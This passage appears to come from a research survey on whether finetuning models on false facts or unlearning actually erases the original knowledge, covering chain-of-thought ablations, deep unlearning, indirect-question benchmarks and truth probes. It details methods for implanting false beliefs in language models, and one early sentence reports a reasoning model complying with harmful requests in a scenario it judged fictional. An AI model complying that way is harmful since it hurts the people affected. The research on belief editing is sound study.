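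Slocum and colleagues had more success with scenarios in which a wrong answer would do real harm. For subtle facts and events before the cutoff, the pretending model gave up the false fact much more often than the SDF model did. This is fairly good evidence that, for those two classes, SDF does more than teach role-play, but it doesn't cover egregious facts, where correct answers are most common. Potential harm also doesn't always stop a model from role-playing. The honey researcher found that R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, complied with harmful requests in a scenario that it called fictional in its written reasoning.

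### Changes of format and language

Unlearning researchers had already found that asking in a new format or language could bring back knowledge that seemed lost. Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) review several cases in *Behemoth*. In 2023, Eldan and Russinovich tried to make a model forget Harry Potter by finetuning it on text that replaced the correct details with other information, a method close to false-fact finetuning. The model appeared to have lost most of what it knew about the books, but when Lynch and colleagues audited it in 2024, they recovered much of that knowledge by asking in more inventive ways.

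Kotha and colleagues, also in 2024, recovered supposedly unlearned answers by translating the prompts into another language. They argue that finetuning often changes how the model identifies the task and leaves its knowledge intact. A model finetuned on English questions learns a new response to them, but the same question in another language may not trigger that response, in which case the model gives its old answer. Iofinova and Alistarh also cite Hong and colleagues, who found in 2025 that finetuning for unlearning often just suppresses the answer in the network's last layer.

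Models trained with SDF have not shown the same weakness. Slocum and colleagues trained theirs on English documents only, then asked the open questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. The answers fitted the false facts as often as in English. They also saw no difference when they surrounded a question with up to ten unrelated and provocative clauses, a common trick for getting past finetuned behavior.

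So SDF does more than attach a false answer to a particular form of English question. But it may still leave the original fact in place. Prompting does, and the prompted models also gave the false answer in all four languages. If finetuning redirects the model whenever a subject comes up, translating the question won't prevent that, because the subject stays the same.

### What the details of an answer can reveal

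A reworded question can cue a memory, prompt the model to reason, and supply new information at the same time. A correct answer shows a residual belief, but any of these three could be responsible for it. For a derivable fact such as the law of gravity, testing more rewordings would mostly find more prompts that produce the correct answer and do little to identify the cause.

The details of an answer can be better evidence than its verdict. The implanted false account of the Kansas vote calls the amendment "Value the Unborn". When Slocum and colleagues asked the prompted model to criticise this account, it replied that the real amendment was called "Value Them Both" and that 59% of voters had rejected it. Nobody could work out the real name or the exact percentage from general knowledge, so the model must have recalled them.

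The AlphaEdit model also gave the real name when told to answer from first principles, so the edit had not removed it. When asked the same questions, the SDF model gave neither the name nor the percentage and repeated the implanted story both times. We would expect this if finetuning had overwritten the original knowledge, but some of that knowledge could also remain and appear only with a cue that nobody has tried.

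## Evidence from removing or changing the written reasoning

A model that reasons in writing before it answers may write something that helps it recall a stored fact, or it may write down premises and derive the fact from them. Chain-of-thought ablation measures how much an answer depends on this writing. Researchers remove, shorten, replace or edit the chain of thought, then check whether the answer changes.

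### Four ways to change the reasoning

The simplest ablation makes the model answer immediately, without writing any reasoning. If it still gives the original fact, it didn't need written reasoning to produce it. If it no longer does, the cause is less clear, because the model has lost computation as well as the content of its reasoning. A 500-token chain of thought gives the model about 500 more forward passes before it answers.

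Replacing the written reasoning with a meaningless phrase, repeated to the same length, separates the effect of the reasoning's content from the effect of the extra computation. If the model does better with this filler than when it answers immediately, the extra computation probably helped. If it does better still with the real reasoning, the content helped too.

Researchers can find out when a model reaches its answer by stopping the chain of thought at several points and asking for an answer each time. If the gravity model gives the inverse square law before it has written anything about orbits, its later sentences about orbits did not produce that answer.

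Researchers test a single step by changing one premise in the chain of thought and letting the model continue from there. For example, they could replace the length of the Martian year with the figure that a cube law would give. If the model then concluded that the cube law was right, it was relying on that premise. If it still gave the inverse square law, it might have recalled the law directly, or it might have used the real length of the year from memory instead of the edited figure.

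### Comparing arbitrary and derivable facts

Comparing arbitrary facts with derivable ones can help to tell recall from inference. Suppose researchers implant false versions of 100 arbitrary facts and 100 derivable facts in a model, then ask it open questions that it could almost never answer correctly by guessing. The figures in this table are invented and show how often the model gives the original fact.

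| Type of fact | Answering at once | With reasoning, if the model infers | With reasoning, if hidden memories survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | 5% | 5% | 40% |
| Derivable | 5% | 40% | 40% |

A rise from 5% to 40% only on the derivable facts suggests that the model is inferring the answers, because it has no information from which to infer the arbitrary facts. An equal rise on both types suggests that the model had stored the facts but could not recall them without reasoning.

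Real results would probably be less clear-cut. If arbitrary facts rose to 20% and derivable facts to 40%, the 15-point rise on arbitrary facts would have to come from recall. The larger rise on derivable facts might reflect inference, or those facts might just be easier to recall because they have more related facts that can act as cues. Researchers could reduce this problem by choosing facts that the model recalled equally well before finetuning. They could also write the reasoning themselves, using related facts that might prompt recall but do not imply the answer.

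The number of facts matters too. A difference between 20% and 40% could easily be luck with only a few facts, but with 100 of each type it is about three standard errors, which is unlikely to be luck.

### Longer reasoning in a finetuned model

Slocum and colleagues tested whether more reasoning would weaken implanted facts. They used Qwen3-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and implanted six false facts with SDF: two egregious, two subtle and two about events before the training cutoff. They lengthened the reasoning in four ways:

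- asking for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps of thought;
- asking for increasingly rigorous analysis from first principles;
- asking the model to think as if for a set time, from five seconds to a full working day;
- forcing an exact number of reasoning tokens, by cutting off longer reasoning and preventing the model from ending its reasoning early.

In every case the researchers also told the model to think critically, consider how reliable its knowledge was, and look for contradictions with other things it knew. None of the four methods consistently reduced belief in the implanted facts. They stopped at about 1,200 reasoning tokens because the model mostly repeated itself beyond that.

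In 10% of cases or fewer, the model's reasoning began with one version of a fact and ended with the other. These switches usually went from the false version to the true one for egregious facts, and from the true version to the false one for more plausible facts.

This result does not support an inference route, which should produce more correct answers when the model can reason for longer. It is consistent with incomplete erasure, but a model that had lost both the fact and the means of deriving it would behave the same way. The model might also still have the premises but not use them. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current reasoning training gives models little incentive to question deeply held beliefs.

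A transcript about the cake fact suggests that at least some original knowledge survived. The model acknowledged that 350°F was common advice but settled on 450°F. Unless the synthetic documents had also mentioned the lower temperature, the model must have kept that figure from before finetuning. The final answer alone would not have shown this evidence.

Reasoning may even have strengthened belief in the implanted facts. When Slocum and colleagues compared model families, Qwen 3 with reasoning switched off showed about 20% less belief than their main Llama model on multiple-choice questions and side-by-side comparisons. They mention no such gap for Qwen 3 with reasoning on.

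Six facts are too few to fill in the two-by-two table, and the researchers did not sort them by how easily a model could derive them. The result was flat in each class of fact, but with two facts per class, one unusual fact could account for half the average. The experiment used open questions and side-by-side comparisons, whereas the gravity model rejected the cube law when asked to criticise a text, and it wrote its criticism out in full. To test whether that rejection depended on written reasoning, researchers could have the model give a one-word verdict on each sentence before writing anything else. If it still marked the cube law as false, it would not have needed a written derivation.

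Because the model commits early, researchers could also write the opening of its reasoning themselves. For an arbitrary fact, they might begin by writing that the usual figure is different from the finetuned one, then let the model supply the figure. If it repeatedly gave the exact original number, the weights would have to contain that number.

### How reasoning helps ordinary models recall facts

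More detailed evidence on recall and inference comes from models that had not been through false-fact finetuning. In their study of February 2026, Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They had each model respond to every question eight times and used another model to grade the responses. The score for a question q is

g(q) = c / (c + i)

where c is the number of correct responses and i the number of incorrect ones, leaving out those too vague to grade. A score above 0.5 is a pass. As explained earlier, encoding a fact takes one pass on the two tasks that include the original passage, while knowing it takes a pass on all four questions without the passage. The standards differ because one success is enough to show that the model stores a fact, while usable knowledge should survive a change of wording.

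Calderon and colleagues asked those four questions with reasoning off and on, and considered three ways in which it might help.

Their example is the Boardwalk, the club where the band Oasis played its first show. A model might name the club correctly because reasoning makes its answers more varied, and one of them happens to be right. It might infer the answer from other facts, such as that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played. Or it might have the name stored, and retrieve it after writing about the band's early history.

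More varied answers would make a model more likely to be right at least once in eight attempts, but would not make it right consistently. Consistency improved in models trained specifically to reason, so variety cannot be the main cause. Inferring the answer from other facts should help whether or not the model has stored the fact in question, while improved recall should help only if it has.

The results favored recall over inference. When the reasoning models could not give a fact reliably without reasoning, they recovered it with reasoning 40–65% of the time if it was encoded and about 5–20% of the time if it was not. Calderon and colleagues concede that inference would also produce some of this gap, since a model that lacks a fact probably lacks related facts too. They still prefer recall as the explanation because each of their facts is a single link between two things and requires no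 chain of deductions. They had also excluded facts that were easy to guess from the passage, so most of the remaining facts were closer to arbitrary than to derivable.

Reasoning helped most where recall was weakest. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, it added 20.1 percentage points on facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages and 11.3 on facts from popular ones. For OpenAI's GPT-5, it added 19 points on questions that reversed the direction of a fact (for example, asking which band first played at the Boardwalk) and 12 on direct questions.

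Gekhman and colleagues used filler to examine how reasoning improves recall. They replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the phrase "Let me think.", repeated to the original length. Compared with answering at once, accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of factual questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. To test whether the reasoning mode alone explained the gain, they also tried the phrase just once. That helped less, so the additional computation does seem to matter. On the first set of questions, filler longer than about 2,000 tokens made results worse, and no amount of filler matched real reasoning.

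To test whether the content of the reasoning mattered, researchers extracted the facts that the model had mentioned in its reasoning and removed any statement that gave the answer away. They then gave the model the remaining facts with reasoning switched off. It did better than when given meaningless text of similar length. For example, the model could not name the tenth king of Nepal when it answered immediately, but could when given the first nine. The earlier kings' names do not logically imply the tenth, so this looks like cued recall.

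Wrong facts in the reasoning had the opposite effect. On the first set of questions, the final answer was correct for 41.4% of the chains of thought whose facts were all true and for 26.4% of those that contained an error. Some of that difference arises because hard questions cause errors in both the reasoning and the answer, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared chains of thought for the same question.

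Neither study finetuned its models on false facts, but their results suggest why longer reasoning helped Qwen so little. A model trained with SDF has learned many invented details that support the implanted fact. If it writes some of these at the start of its reasoning, they may cue the false answer, as the list of kings cued a true one.

The encoding tasks would need some changes before use on such a model. They give the model an encyclopedia passage, which is close to the kind of text that SDF uses to teach the false version. The model might complete the passage with the implanted fact even if it still stored the original, and researchers would then record the original as missing. A safer design would be to identify the encoded facts before finetuning, implant false versions, and then measure how many of the originals return with reasoning. If encoded arbitrary facts returned much more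 often than arbitrary facts the model never encoded, that would be good evidence of incomplete erasure.

### Facts that remain in the reasoning

Chains of thought can contain facts that no longer appear in a model's answers. Yoon, Jeung and No (2025), in *R-TOFU*, studied this in a small reasoning model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1. They took existing questions and answers about 200 invented authors, wrote reasoning for each answer, and finetuned the model on all of it. They then tried to make the model unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of the material. The model could not have learned about these invented people in pretraining, and many of the details would be hard to infer.

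Some of the unlearning methods trained only the final answer. One replaced it with "I don't know" and left the reasoning out of the loss. After this method had removed 1% of the material, the forgetting score was 0.92 for answers and 0.08 for reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 5%, the scores were 0.77 and 0.004. The reasoning score combines word overlap, similarity of meaning and another model's judgement, using an average that drops close to zero if any one of them does. A score of 0.004 therefore means that the old reasoning was almost intact by at least one measure, but not necessarily by all three.

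The training didn't target the reasoning, so it isn't surprising that the facts remained there. Finetuning on documents that state false facts also doesn't train chains of thought directly, so a finetuned model could mention an original fact in its reasoning and still give the implanted one as its answer, as Qwen may have done with the oven temperature.

Yoon and colleagues also found that suppressing the reasoning could bring facts back. They forced the model either to leave its reasoning empty or to write only a short statement that it could answer without much thought. In one experiment, they had trained the model to say "I don't know" in both its reasoning and its answer. By the fourth pass through the training data, it appeared to have forgotten the facts completely when it reasoned normally, but its answers still overlapped heavily with the originals when its reasoning was suppressed.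 The model may have learned to start refusing in its reasoning, so that skipping the reasoning also skipped the refusal.

A researcher who expects reasoning to help would miss this kind of survival. The survival of details that the model could not infer is strong evidence of incomplete erasure. Word overlap needs a baseline, though, because answers often repeat words from the question. Before learning anything about the invented authors, the model already scored 0.40 on the facts it would later have to forget, and it scored 0.74 after learning them.

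### Removing a reasoning step from the weights

Editing a premise in a chain of thought changes the text but not the model's knowledge. The model might replace a false premise with the true one from memory without writing the correction, or it might accept the false premise just because it appears in the prompt. To avoid both problems, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) changed the model's weights in *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*.

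In one study, researchers had a model write a chain of thought for a multiple-choice question and split it into sentences. For each sentence, they finetuned the model to make that sentence's main words less likely, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on sentences from other questions. They then asked the original question again without written reasoning. If the answer changed, they concluded that the model had been relying on the information in that sentence. They used only questions that the model had originally answered the same way with and without reasoning, because they assumed it reached both answers by the same internal route.

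On school science questions, this changed 39.6% of the answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Inserting a mistake into the written reasoning, a method Lanham and colleagues proposed in 2023, changed 16.2%. The gap was wider on questions about common misconceptions (68.5% against 25.0%), but there was almost no gap on questions about sports (29.3% against 30.0%).

The method could test whether a finetuned model reaches its answer by inference. Researchers could take a sentence about planetary orbits from the gravity model's own reasoning, make the model unlearn it, and ask about gravity again. If the model also stopped giving the inverse square law, it had probably been deriving the law from the orbits.

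That conclusion depends on unlearning the sentence without disturbing anything else. Tutek and colleagues checked for side effects and found that scores on a broad test of knowledge fell by no more than 0.3 points, and that at least about 95% of answers to other questions from the same sets stayed the same. They did not remove the target sentences completely, because doing so would have damaged the model's ability to write. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the probability of the target sentence fell by an average of 21% to 48%, depending on the question set.

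*Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought* (Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues, 2026) added controls that these checks lacked. In repeats of the experiment, the model unlearned either an unrelated sentence of similar length or the original sentence with its words shuffled. The table gives averages over four sets of questions for the same 8-billion-parameter model.

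| What the model unlearned | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The original reasoning step | 36.3% |
| An unrelated sentence | 22.1% |
| The original step with its words shuffled | 24.7% |

Unlearning unrelated content changed about three-fifths as many answers as unlearning the real reasoning step. In one example, the model had chosen eyeglasses as an object that refracts light, but changed its answer after unlearning a sentence about how long something takes to decompose.

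This is partly because the measure counts an answer as changed if it differs after unlearning any step, at any of five stages of training. With a four-step chain of thought, an answer has 20 chances to change. On the science questions, Tutek and colleagues found that unlearning a step changed about 1.7% of answers to other questions. If each of the 20 chances were independent and carried that risk, about 29% of answers would change by accident. The five stages for each step are not independent, so the true figure is probably lower. If they always gave the same result, it would be about 7%. Either way, a side effect that looks negligible in one modified model becomes substantial when the measure combines results from many.

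Subtracting the control for unrelated sentences leaves 14.2 percentage points, which may reflect real dependence on the reasoning step. Mitsuhashi and colleagues warn that this subtraction may be imperfect, since some sentences could change the weights more than others. In the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, the difference between the real step and the controls was much smaller. They suggest that larger models may have more ways of reaching the same answer, so losing one matters less, but they did not test this. If they are right, a large model that keeps its answer after one premise is removed gives only weak evidence that it did not infer that answer.

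### Reasoning that the text does not show

Even in a careful ablation, researchers cannot assume that a chain of thought describes how the model found its answer. Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemini what year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Gemini got the year wrong when it answered immediately and got it right when it reasoned first, but the reasoning only restated the question and described a plan to search for the answer. Long filler text also led to the correct year, but short filler text did not. The model apparently needed the extra computation, and the content of its reasoning contributed little.

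People are also poor at identifying which reasoning steps affect a model's answer. Tutek and colleagues asked participants to rate how well each step supported the answer. The ratings had a correlation of only 0.15 with how much the answer's probability fell when the model unlearned that step. So even if the gravity model mentioned planetary orbits convincingly, that would be weak evidence that it had used them to reach its answer.

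A model can also infer an answer without writing out its reasoning. Tutek and colleagues measured answers given without a chain of thought, so any real dependence of those answers on the unlearned steps must come from processing inside the network. Adding filler cannot distinguish this unwritten inference from recall, because the extra computation could help with either.

Applying the same ablations to arbitrary and derivable facts in one finetuned model would address both problems, because nobody would have to interpret the reasoning. Slocum and colleagues varied the reasoning of a finetuned model without separating the two types of fact, while Calderon and colleagues studied mostly hard-to-derive facts in models without implanted facts. A combined experiment would have the model answer every question immediately, after filler, and after full reasoning, then repeat the tests on the model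 before finetuning. If filler restored arbitrary facts in the finetuned model, neither written premises nor hidden inference could explain this.

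## Evidence on rebuilding a fact from related facts

A model can infer a lost fact only if it still has the facts that imply it. False-fact finetuning will often leave those facts in place, because the training loss depends only on the text of the documents. For example, the gravity model's figure for the length of the Martian year changes only if training alters weights that the figure depends on, or if the universe context gives a new figure for the documents to repeat.

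### Linked facts that change separately

Iofinova and Alistarh tested how far a change to one fact carries over to others. They trained a small model (31 million weights) only on artificial facts, so they knew everything it had learned. In one version, the training text stated linked sets of three facts, equivalent to "Mary works at Acme", "Acme is in Springfield" and "Mary lives in Springfield". They then finetuned the model to give Mary a different employer, and the model's answer for her home town changed in almost none of the tests.

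The model had apparently memorized each person's town instead of working it out from the employer. Its capacity also suggests this. It could learn about 120,000 people accurately when their facts were unrelated, but only about 80,000 when the facts were linked. Storing every employer's location would have taken only about 41,000 bits, compared with the 21 million bits in the unrelated version, so a model that inferred the towns should have had room for nearly as many people when the facts were linked.

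One attribute could be changed or forgotten without the other, even when the two had always matched. ROME, which edits weights directly, changed a person's first attribute every time but the matching one only 90% of the time. When full finetuning made the model forget the first attribute for everyone, the model kept the second almost entirely.

This small model's training text stated every implied fact hundreds of times, so the model had little need to infer anything. A large model's training text states many implied facts rarely or never, so the model may have to derive them. Changing one premise should then affect more of its answers.

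### Deductive closure and deep unlearning

The deductive closure of a set of facts is the set plus everything that follows from it under given rules. Suppose a model has learned that Xavier Ross is Camila Flores's husband and that he is Wyatt Ross's father. Under the rule that a husband's child is also his wife's child, the closure includes a third fact, that Wyatt is Camila's child. Unlearning only the third fact achieves little, because anyone who can extract the other two can deduce it.

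The example comes from Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, who gave the problem a formal statement. Let K be the facts the model knew at first, U the facts that training removed, R the rules, and Ω the deductive closure. Training has deeply unlearned a fact k if

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

This means that k does not follow from the facts that remain. If k is gone but still follows from those facts, the unlearning is superficial.

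To unlearn Camila's child deeply, a method must remove that fact and either the marriage or Xavier's fatherhood. Each of these pairs is a minimal deep unlearning set, meaning that keeping either fact in the pair would make the target deducible again. Wu and colleagues score a method on recall and accuracy. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, measured on the set it came closest to removing in full. Accuracy is the share of all the other facts that the model kept. Removing only the target gives a recall of 0.5 and an accuracy of 1. Removing all three facts gives a recall of 1 and an accuracy of 0, because the one fact outside the minimal set was removed too.

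For their experiment, they invented 100 people across four generations, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts (birth years, birthplaces and jobs) and 48 rules linking the relationships. They finetuned four models until each had memorized the facts, then tried to remove 55 of the family facts, one at a time, with four methods:

- gradient ascent runs training in reverse, so that the target text becomes less likely;
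- negative preference optimization (NPO) does something similar but limits how far the model moves from its original state;
- the task vector method overtrains a copy of the model on the target, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original;
- "Who's Harry Potter", named after Eldan and Russinovich's work, also uses an overtrained copy, but adjusts the output probabilities instead of the weights.

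The table shows the average accuracy that remained once a method had reached a recall of at least 0.8.

| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (1.5 billion weights) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion) | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

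Even in the best result, the model lost 23% of the facts it should have kept when one fact was removed. The threshold is also lenient, because the target still follows from the remaining facts at any recall below 1. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone with little other loss, so the damage came from trying to remove the premises too, and a single target could have more than ten of them.

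The facts lost were mostly on the same topic as the target. In the two Llama models, gradient ascent preserved more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships. The training had no information about which facts implied the target, so it weakened family facts in general, including many that were irrelevant to the answer.

These scores show whether someone with the rules could deduce the fact, but not whether the model does so when asked. The rules also treat every link as certain, although Xavier could have had Wyatt with someone other than Camila. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* points out that links between real facts are often uncertain or depend on context. The inference from the planets' orbits to the inverse square law is much more certain than most.

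### Six kinds of indirect question

*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* asks the model itself indirect questions. The questions in its benchmark cover six kinds of reasoning and don't state the unlearned fact. The examples below come from the benchmark, except the one for Leibniz's law, which is an illustration.

| Kind of reasoning | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical syllogism | Follows a chain of facts | On which continent did Louis Joseph hold citizenship? (He was a citizen of France.) |
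| Modus ponens | Applies a general rule to a case | What is Harry Potter responsible for as a Quidditch Seeker? (Seekers catch the Snitch.) |
| Leibniz's law | Uses another name for the same thing | A fact learned about Lily Evans, asked about Lily Potter |
| Conjunctive composition | Finds what two things share | What do Hedwig and Pigwidgeon have in common? (Both are owls.) |
| Disjunctive syllogism | Eliminates an alternative | If Scrimgeour is not the Minister, who is? (Fudge.) |
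| Modus tollens | Reasons back from a failed consequence | If all Dumbledore's students learn advanced magic and X does not, what follows? (X is not his student.) |

The researchers tested six unlearning methods on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and Qwen3 with 14 and 32 billion. Three of the methods were gradient ascent, NPO and task vectors. The fourth, representation misdirection (RMU), disrupts the activations that the unwanted material produces. Prefix-aware localized unlearning (PALU) evens out the probabilities of the model's top predictions at the start of a sensitive answer. Attention shifting (AS) makes the model attend less to the key words.

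Their score, forget quality, compares accuracy after unlearning with accuracy before:

forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before)

A score of 100% means that the model no longer answers any of the questions correctly, and a negative score means that it answers more of them correctly than before. These are the scores for Llama 3.1, in per cent:

| Method | Direct | Chain | Rule | Other name | Shared feature | Elimination | Modus tollens |
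|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72 | 83 | 77 | 69 | 75 | 33 | 89 |
| NPO | 72 | 61 | 63 | 60 | 44 | 31 | 27 |
| Task vector | 59 | 64 | 53 | 40 | 69 | 35 | 28 |
| PALU | 21 | 11 | −26 | 76 | 81 | 79 | 15 |
| RMU | 22 | 33 | 7 | 82 | 88 | 81 | 11 |
| AS | 6 | −16 | −55 | 62 | 73 | 71 | −44 |

A method's success on direct questions poorly predicts its success on indirect ones. NPO removed 72% of the original accuracy on direct questions but only 31% on elimination questions. On the 14-billion-weight Qwen model, the first three methods also did worst on elimination questions, with gradient ascent and NPO scoring only 7% and 5%.

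Some of these low scores probably have causes other than surviving knowledge. The modus tollens example states both of its premises, so a model that had never heard of Dumbledore could answer it by logic alone. Elimination questions narrow the choices, which makes guessing easier. If the original model was right 80% of the time and guessing succeeded half the time, forget quality could not exceed 38% even after complete forgetting. The negative scores are also hard to explain by leaked knowledge, since unlearning is unlikely to add knowledge. Perhaps the training changed how the model approaches such questions.

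### Recalling the conclusion without the steps

Chain questions are also ambiguous evidence, because a model can answer them without knowing the intermediate fact. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* describes a model that can no longer give Tom Cruise's nationality but can still name the continent of his country. The model might still have the nationality and use it as a hidden step, or it might have learned the continent directly from text that calls him a North American actor. A guess would also be right fairly often, because there are few continents.

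A question that takes a person two steps may therefore take a model only one. The edit in Iofinova and Alistarh's experiment showed that the small model could answer where Mary lived without using the fact about her employer. Researchers could test a larger model the same way, by implanting a false version of an intermediate fact and asking for the conclusion. If they taught the model that Cruise is Japanese and it then answered that his country is in Asia, it must have used his nationality. If it still answered North America, it had probably either recalled the continent directly or kept the old nationality. Asking for his nationality would help distinguish the two.

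The benchmark also tests a different inference from the one needed to restore the inverse square law. Its chain questions usually use the unlearned fact as a step towards the answer, whereas restoring the law would require the model to infer the lost fact itself from other facts. A correct answer about Cruise's continent would be evidence that the model still knew his nationality or his continent, but not that it had rebuilt the nationality.

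### How far an implanted fact spreads

Experiments on the small Llama models mentioned earlier give some idea of how synthetic document finetuning (SDF) affects neighboring beliefs. A researcher trained Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights on three false facts, one at a time: bad advice about baking cakes (such as using frozen butter), the 2024 discovery of a dwarf planet called MakeMake II, and the claim that the results of mathematical expressions depend on geographical location.

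For each false fact, the researcher had a language model write 20 statements that the fact would make more likely, 20 negations of those statements and 20 unrelated controls, then checked them by hand. For the false fact about a new dwarf planet, one of the likelier statements was that schools had updated their science curricula in 2025. One control was that sloths can hold their breath longer than dolphins. A probe then estimated the probability that the model being tested treated each statement as true. The table gives the average change in this probability after training, on a scale from 0 to 1.

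| Implanted fact | 3B: the fact itself | 3B: its consequences | 8B: the fact itself | 8B: its consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake baking | +0.53 | +0.27 | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| Dwarf planet | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| Location-dependent mathematics | +0.21 | +0.10 | +0.54 | +0.16 |

The plausibility score for the dwarf planet claim changed little because it started high in both models, at 0.94 and 0.85. In the smaller model, scores for the consequences rose with all three facts, but scores for the controls changed too, so some of the rise may have been unrelated to the implanted fact. In the larger model, the control scores mostly changed little. Scores for the consequences rose clearly only for the mathematics claim, where scores for their negations also fell by 0.26.

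Related statements changed even when the model had a strong prior about them. Consequences that started with low scores rose most, and those that started high tended to fall, with a rank correlation of −0.67 between the starting score and the change. Random error in the scores can produce this pattern, but it should then have appeared in the controls too, and they showed no consistent trend. General blurring may have contributed, because training on false facts also brought the scores of plainly true and plainly false statements closer together. Slocum and colleagues found that implausible facts were harder to implant, but they measured the implanted facts, not related statements.

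All these statements are consequences of the false fact. To infer the true fact, a model needs premises that support it, as the length of the Martian year supports the inverse square law. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* also distinguishes the effects of a changed fact from the facts that support a target. In the 8-billion-weight model, belief in the baking advice rose sharply while belief in its consequences barely changed, so it would be surprising if training had changed belief in the premises, though the experiment did not measure this.

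### Falsifying the supporting facts

Falsifying the supporting facts along with the target, the test proposed earlier for derivable facts, would go as follows with the gravity model:

1. Ask the original model about the facts that support the inverse square law, and keep the ones it knows well.
2. Implant only the cube law in one copy, and measure how often the copy gives the inverse square law when asked to criticize a text.
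3. In another copy, implant the cube law together with false supporting facts that agree with it, such as a Martian year of 848 days.
4. Confirm that this copy no longer gives the true supporting facts, then ask it to criticize the same text.

If the model still gives the correct answer after the last step, it probably retains the original law. If it doesn't, it may have been inferring the law from the facts it has now lost.

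A correct answer in the last step could also come from a supporting fact that the researchers missed. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* shows how many there can be by mapping the relationships in the Harry Potter books. It uses 100 target facts chosen for having many supporting paths. A path is a set of linked facts that together imply the target. For example, Arthur being the father of both Ron and Ginny Weasley implies that they are siblings. For Gemma 4, a Google model with 31 billion weights, the map contained an average of 28 valid paths per target that the model knew. A search without the map found about half as many.

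The researchers made models unlearn the targets alone, the targets with every supporting fact the search had found, or the targets with a minimum cut. A minimum cut is the lowest-weight set of facts whose removal breaks every path. Facts that the model holds more confidently have higher weights. Ron and Ginny are also both Molly's children, so a cut must break the path through each parent. The table gives results for gradient ascent. A path scores 1 if the model gets any fact on it wrong, and otherwise scores the proportional fall in confidence in its weakest fact. "Nearby facts" is the share of answers that stayed the same for facts close to the target but outside its supporting paths.

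| What the model unlearned | Qwen3.5: paths broken | Qwen3.5: nearby facts | Gemma 4: paths broken | Gemma 4: nearby facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.96 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Targets and a minimum cut | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

These scores cover only the supporting facts, so they do not show whether the model could still name Ron's sister. When Gemma unlearned every supporting fact, it kept none of its nearby answers, and its general reasoning score also fell to zero. This is a serious problem for the test, because if a model in that state stopped giving the original fact, that would not show whether it had been inferring that fact.

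Training on the targets alone also broke most of the paths in Qwen, which seems to conflict with the idea that neighbors stay in place. But with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Slocum and colleagues used for SDF, gradient ascent on the targets alone scored only 0.11. Three of the other four methods scored below zero, meaning Qwen became, on average, more confident in the weakest links. False-fact finetuning has a different objective, but this result gives some reason to expect that the facts supporting the true version of an implanted fact survive LoRA training.

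### Arbitrary facts as a control

The same difficulty arises, less obviously, with milder training than Gemma's. The additional false documents could make the original fact harder to recover if it survives, but they might also erase it by changing more of the weights.

Arbitrary facts can help measure the unwanted effect of wider training. Researchers could implant a false founding year for the World Health Organization in one copy of a model, and in another copy also falsify the organization's headquarters and first director. Neither extra detail implies the year, so if the true year were harder to recover from the second copy, the wider training would have to be the cause. The figures below are invented and show how often a model gives the original fact.

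| Type of fact | Target falsified alone | Target and related facts falsified |
|---|---|---|
| Derivable | 40% | 10% |
| Arbitrary | 40% | 30% |

The wider training costs 10 points on the arbitrary facts and 30 on the derivable ones. The difference of 20 points is an estimate of how much inference had contributed:

(40 − 10) − (40 − 30) = 20

The subtraction works only if wider training weakens both types of memory at the same rate. If recall of the arbitrary facts had already fallen to chance after the first round, it could not drop further, and the control could not measure how much the wider training weakened memory.

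Some kinds of knowledge seem harder to remove than others. *GONE* (2026) found that commonsense relations were considerably harder to unlearn than specific facts from the database Wikidata, and suggested that models store common sense more deeply in their weights. But commonsense relations also have many supporting facts, so a model might have lost a relation and inferred it again from them. The result fits either explanation, and it makes derivable and arbitrary real-world facts difficult to match for comparison.

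Using invented facts would avoid the need to match derivable facts with arbitrary ones, because the same fact could be derivable in one copy of a model and arbitrary in another. Researchers could teach both copies that Camila's child is Wyatt, but teach only one that Camila is married to Xavier and that Xavier is Wyatt's father. The other copy would learn as many facts about the same people that do not imply the answer, because related facts might merely prompt recall. If both copies then went through the same false-fact finetuning, and the true answer came back more often in the copy with the premises, inference would be the likely reason.

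## Evidence from the model's internal activations

A model can answer with the implanted fact while its activations still represent that fact as false, or the original fact as true. Researchers test for this by training a classifier on the activations, translating them into words, or copying them from one model into another to see what information they carry.

### How a truth probe works

When a language model reads a statement, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token. A truth probe takes the list h from one layer, usually at the last token of the statement, and computes

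p(true) = σ(w · h + b)

where w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ converts the result into a value between 0 and 1. To train the probe, researchers run the model on statements they know to be true or false, and adjust w and b until the value is high for the true ones and low for the false ones. The language model itself doesn't change.

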